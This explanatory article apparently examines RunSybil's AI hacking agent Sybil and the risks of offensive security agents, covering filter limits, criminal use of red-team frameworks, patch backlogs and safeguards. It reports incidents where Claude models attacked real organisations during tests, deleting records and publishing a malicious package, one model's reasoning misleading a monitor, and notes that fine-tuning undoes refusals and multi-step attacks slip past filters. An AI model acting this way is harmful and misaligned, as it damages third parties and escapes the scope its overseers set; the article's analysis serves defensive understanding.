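An agent that finds vulnerabilities in a customer's systems can also find them in other people's. Herbert-Voss doubts that AI developers can stop criminals by blocking bad users one at a time. A request for a program that locks every file on a computer may come from a student learning how ransomware works (software that holds a victim's files hostage for payment) or from a criminal about to use it, and the wording is the same in both cases. He therefore argues that defenders have to find their own flaws before attackers do, which is the service RunSybil sells.

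A hypothetical calculation supports his argument. If a developer received a million security questions a day, 100 of them from criminals, and its filter judged 99% of questions correctly, the filter would block 99 of the criminals' questions and about 10,000 innocent ones.

Filters can block some attacks, so "cannot work" is too strong. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked three real break-ins that its models carried out during tests. But filters also hinder honest testers, as when Claude Code refused to take part in the authorised university test. And they can't prevent attacks that use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a filter.

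### The Black Hat Asia talk

In April 2026, soon after Anthropic had given a limited group access to Claude Mythos Preview, Herbert-Voss spoke at Black Hat Asia, a security conference in Singapore. According to Digital Today, which retells a report in The Register, he argued that several open-weight models together can match Mythos at finding bugs, and that many organisations need such alternatives, partly because Mythos is expensive.

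Later evidence gives some support for combining models. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that the security vendor Echo ran three models, including a newer Mythos, on the same open-source code. After Echo removed repeats and false positives, 121 possible flaws remained. Only one appeared in all three models' results, and 100 appeared in just one model's. On average, each model found about 48 of the 121, or 39%. A company that tests with one model may therefore miss most of these flaws and leave them for a criminal using another model to find.

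Echo's test doesn't show that open-weight models are as good as Mythos. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* addresses that comparison more directly. AISLE, which also sells security software, showed small open-weight models two flaws that Mythos had discovered. The models recognised the flaws, but AISLE had told them which code to examine and what sort of flaw to look for. In the university study, ARTEMIS also found some flaws only after such hints.

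Herbert-Voss has a commercial reason to play down the choice of model. If any decent model will do, customers should pay for the harness around it, which is what RunSybil builds. But a fund that Anthropic helps run has invested in RunSybil, so he also had some reason to be polite about Mythos.

Accounts of what he said about Mythos conflict. Digital Today reports that he called it strong on everything from easy bugs to complex ones, while daily.dev, summarising another report, says he saw major gains only on shallow, low-severity bugs. Both accounts are second-hand, and daily.dev's is hard to reconcile with the hundreds of serious flaws that Anthropic had reported by May.

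According to the daily.dev summary, Herbert-Voss also said that the time from bug to exploit fell from five months in 2023 to ten hours in 2026, a roughly 360-fold drop. He still expects people to be needed to check findings and judge how much harm a flaw could do. Echo's models produced 446 findings before the clean-up, so there is a lot to check. According to The Register's subheading, which appears in PulseAugur's *Open source AI models match proprietary tools for bug finding, expert says*, he does not expect automated bug finding to eliminate jobs. He may well be right, but saying so also helps RunSybil sell its product.

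Herbert-Voss cites the precedent of fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs to see which crash it. Fuzzers could have given criminals an endless supply of flaws in the 2000s, but software makers ran them too and fixed much of what they found. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a fuzzer just produces a crash, and someone skilled then has to work out whether it is exploitable. Herbert-Voss himself says that Mythos can chain exploits without help, so a shortage of skilled people no longer slows attackers down as much as it did then.

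### The case for teaching agents to hack

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed argument for his position. It argues that tailored attacks take so much skilled labour that criminals save them for rich targets and use generic tools on everyone else. An AI agent can change this even if it is a poor hacker, because each failed attempt costs so little.

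An attack is profitable if a successful break-in brings in more than the cost of one attempt divided by the chance of success. To use invented numbers, a team of people who spend $10,000 per target and succeed half the time need victims worth at least $20,000. With an agent that costs $50 per attempt and succeeds once in 100 attempts, victims need to be worth only $5,000. Businesses worth between $5,000 and $20,000 to a criminal therefore become profitable targets.

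Zhuo and colleagues then argue that each of the usual protections fails against a determined criminal. Removing hacking material from training data leaves a model's general ability to reason about code. A little further training can undo its tendency to refuse. Filters check single requests, but an attack can consist of many steps that each look harmless. These protections are all weakest when attackers run the model on their own computers. The paper concludes that defenders need attacking agents of their own to learn which flaws real attackers would exploit and fix them sooner.

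They also answer the objection that criminals will find agents too unreliable to bother with. They reply that phishing kits were also unreliable at first but still made money. The paper appeared in February 2026, and by November its prediction that criminals would use agents anyway looked correct.

The paper only partly supports a product like Sybil, though. Zhuo and colleagues want to confine attacking agents to audited replicas of real systems, with no connection to the public internet. They would release only suggested repairs, tests, and separate agents that can defend but not attack, all based on what the attacking agents find. Sybil instead attacks software that is already running. A customer could come closer to the proposal by giving Sybil an isolated copy, but the copy would not contain the forgotten servers that the Discovery Agent is supposed to find.

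### Whether attackers gain more

David Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks that attackers gain more from AI, at least for now. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) sets out his reasoning. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal of success because an exploit either works or doesn't, and a failed attempt usually does the attacker no harm. A defender's agent often can't tell whether it has succeeded, and its mistakes damage the systems it is supposed to protect. For example, a bad firewall rule can shut down a business as thoroughly as an intruder can. A person therefore has to approve each defensive action, which slows the defense.

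This argument applies only partly to penetration testing, because testing is the one part of defence that works like an attack. Sybil gets the same clear signal as a criminal's agent, and can also have the source code. But this advantage ends once Sybil has reported its findings. Someone still has to repair a live system without breaking it, and Chismon's argument applies in full to that work.

The one controlled experiment on this question, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), set agents to attack and defend in hacking contests. Defenders succeeded 23.9% of the time when they also had to keep their service running, and 15.2% when they had to prevent every intrusion as well. Neither rate differed significantly from the attackers'. The study presents this as evidence against an attacker advantage, but its small samples could easily have missed a real difference. Contests also leave out most of what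 slows defence in a company, such as getting permission to restart a server.

### Testing tools in criminal hands

A second objection is that attackers get hold of tools built for defenders. HexStrike-AI and Villager, two AI testing tools that anyone could download, raised this concern in 2025, and a year later the NCSC was reporting actual attacks.

*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC was warning of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but that experts had still not seen it as of 3 November 2026. Three weeks later, Chismon and two colleagues reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Attackers were using agent frameworks designed for red teams, with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

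*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the post names six frameworks. The most prominent is Artex, which attackers reportedly used to compromise the European Commission in October. Sybil is not among the six, and these reports do not connect RunSybil to the attacks.

*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a case from the security company CrowdStrike. An attacker chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked an agent to find a way in, without saying which services to try. After 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it send commands to a database. CrowdStrike says dozens of groups now leave such decisions to agents, and that even older open-weight models work well enough in a good harness.

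Neither Martin nor Johnson gives a number for the rise. The NCSC also says today's frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, so its account may leave out quieter attackers.

Both sides can use this evidence. Critics can point out that people who meant to help defenders built the tools. Herbert-Voss can point out that the attackers exploited ordinary, known weaknesses, and the NCSC says good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. Sybil is supposed to find this kind of weakness, so a company that tested first and fixed what it found would probably have been safer. But some victims may have already known about their flaws and not fixed them, and another list of flaws would not have helped them.

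### Flaws found faster than people fix them

The best figures on repairs come from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and its partners use Mythos to look for flaws in important software. On 22 May 2026, about six weeks after the launch, Anthropic's public dashboard listed 1,596 vulnerabilities that the company had disclosed to 281 open-source projects (quoted in Openwall 2026). Anthropic knew of patches for 97 of them, or 6%. For high and critical flaws alone, an article reposted on longform.social gives Anthropic's count as 530 disclosed and 75 patched, or 14%.

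In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier finds it suspicious that maintainers had patched so few flaws, and he objects that Anthropic withholds the details. There are innocent explanations for both. Anthropic follows the industry convention of keeping a flaw private for 90 days so that the software's owners can fix it, and in May the project was only halfway through that period. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers with little time, and some had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

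The backlog of reported flaws grew over time. About five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's ledger and 2,096 that Anthropic had reported without a confirmed fix. Since May, fixes had risen by 105 and open reports by about 600. More than 90% of the findings had not yet reached a maintainer, because people have to validate them first.

Projects with more staff do better at patching. According to the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, Linux kernel developers patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) describes a programme with OpenAI that sends engineers to help more than 30 open-source projects fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic also plans to shift its support gradually from finding flaws to fixing them.

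RunSybil's customers are in a better position than volunteers because they own the software that Sybil tests, pay engineers to maintain it, and get their reports privately. But they also depend on other people's software. A published patch for that software shows attackers what was wrong, so anyone who installs it late is in more danger than before. The NCSC has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", and Johnson writes that hurried patching appears to have contributed to outages in the United States. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does great damage but clears out the dry brush.

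### Tests that reached real systems

An agent can also do harm when everyone involved means well. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations during hacking exercises. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. None of the instructions specified which systems the models were allowed to attack. Anthropic had earlier named Irregular as the partner whose test environment was involved. RunSybil was not involved in these tests.

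In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. It downloaded the company's user data and deleted records. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and fifteen outside systems installed it. Clear instructions would not have been enough to prevent this. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. In replays, stronger hints did not change its behaviour much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulation of a similar situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for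 two newer models.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at AISI in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions. The institute had given the model internet access deliberately, not through a configuration mistake. RunSybil was not involved in that test either.

Such incidents are rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious as its four. The models were also running without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released versions. But a product like Sybil could plausibly make the Opus 4.7 mistake with a forgotten server. Anthropic believes that cutting off internet access would have prevented all four of its incidents, but RunSybil can't rely on that when its customers' systems are on the internet.

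### Safeguards

A vendor can ask for proof of authorisation before a test begins. For example, it can have customers place a code on each website they claim to own, which stops someone from ordering an attack on a rival. RunSybil has not explained publicly how it checks what its customers own.

The vendor and customer can also agree on a scope, a list of the systems and actions the test may include. Software outside the model should enforce the list by blocking connections to any other address, because a model can reason its way to ignoring a written instruction. Mythos 5's reasoning even led one of Anthropic's monitoring systems to treat the attack as simulated. RunSybil has not said how Sybil enforces the limits its customers set.

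A vendor that hosts its agent runs it on its own computers instead of giving customers a copy, so it can keep records and cut off anyone who misuses the service. This is impossible with a tool that criminals have already downloaded. Sybil is probably hosted, since customers connect their code to it, but RunSybil has published few details. Hosting also collects customers' unfixed flaws in one place, so a break-in at the vendor could expose all of them.

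Model developers can restrict their most capable hacking models to vetted users, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Cyber. This slows criminals down, but they can get around it by buying resold accounts or using open-weight models. If Herbert-Voss is right that a combination of open-weight models can match Mythos, vetting protects much less than its supporters hope. Outsiders can't tell whether RunSybil has vetted access to any restricted model.

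Finally, someone needs to be able to stop a run. MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the NCSC advised organisations to limit what agents can reach, monitor them and keep the ability to shut them down. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, long enough for someone to step in if they had noticed. The agent in Argentina needed only 90 minutes, so an automatic stop is safer than relying on someone to check the next morning. RunSybil has not said who can stop a Sybil test, or how quickly.
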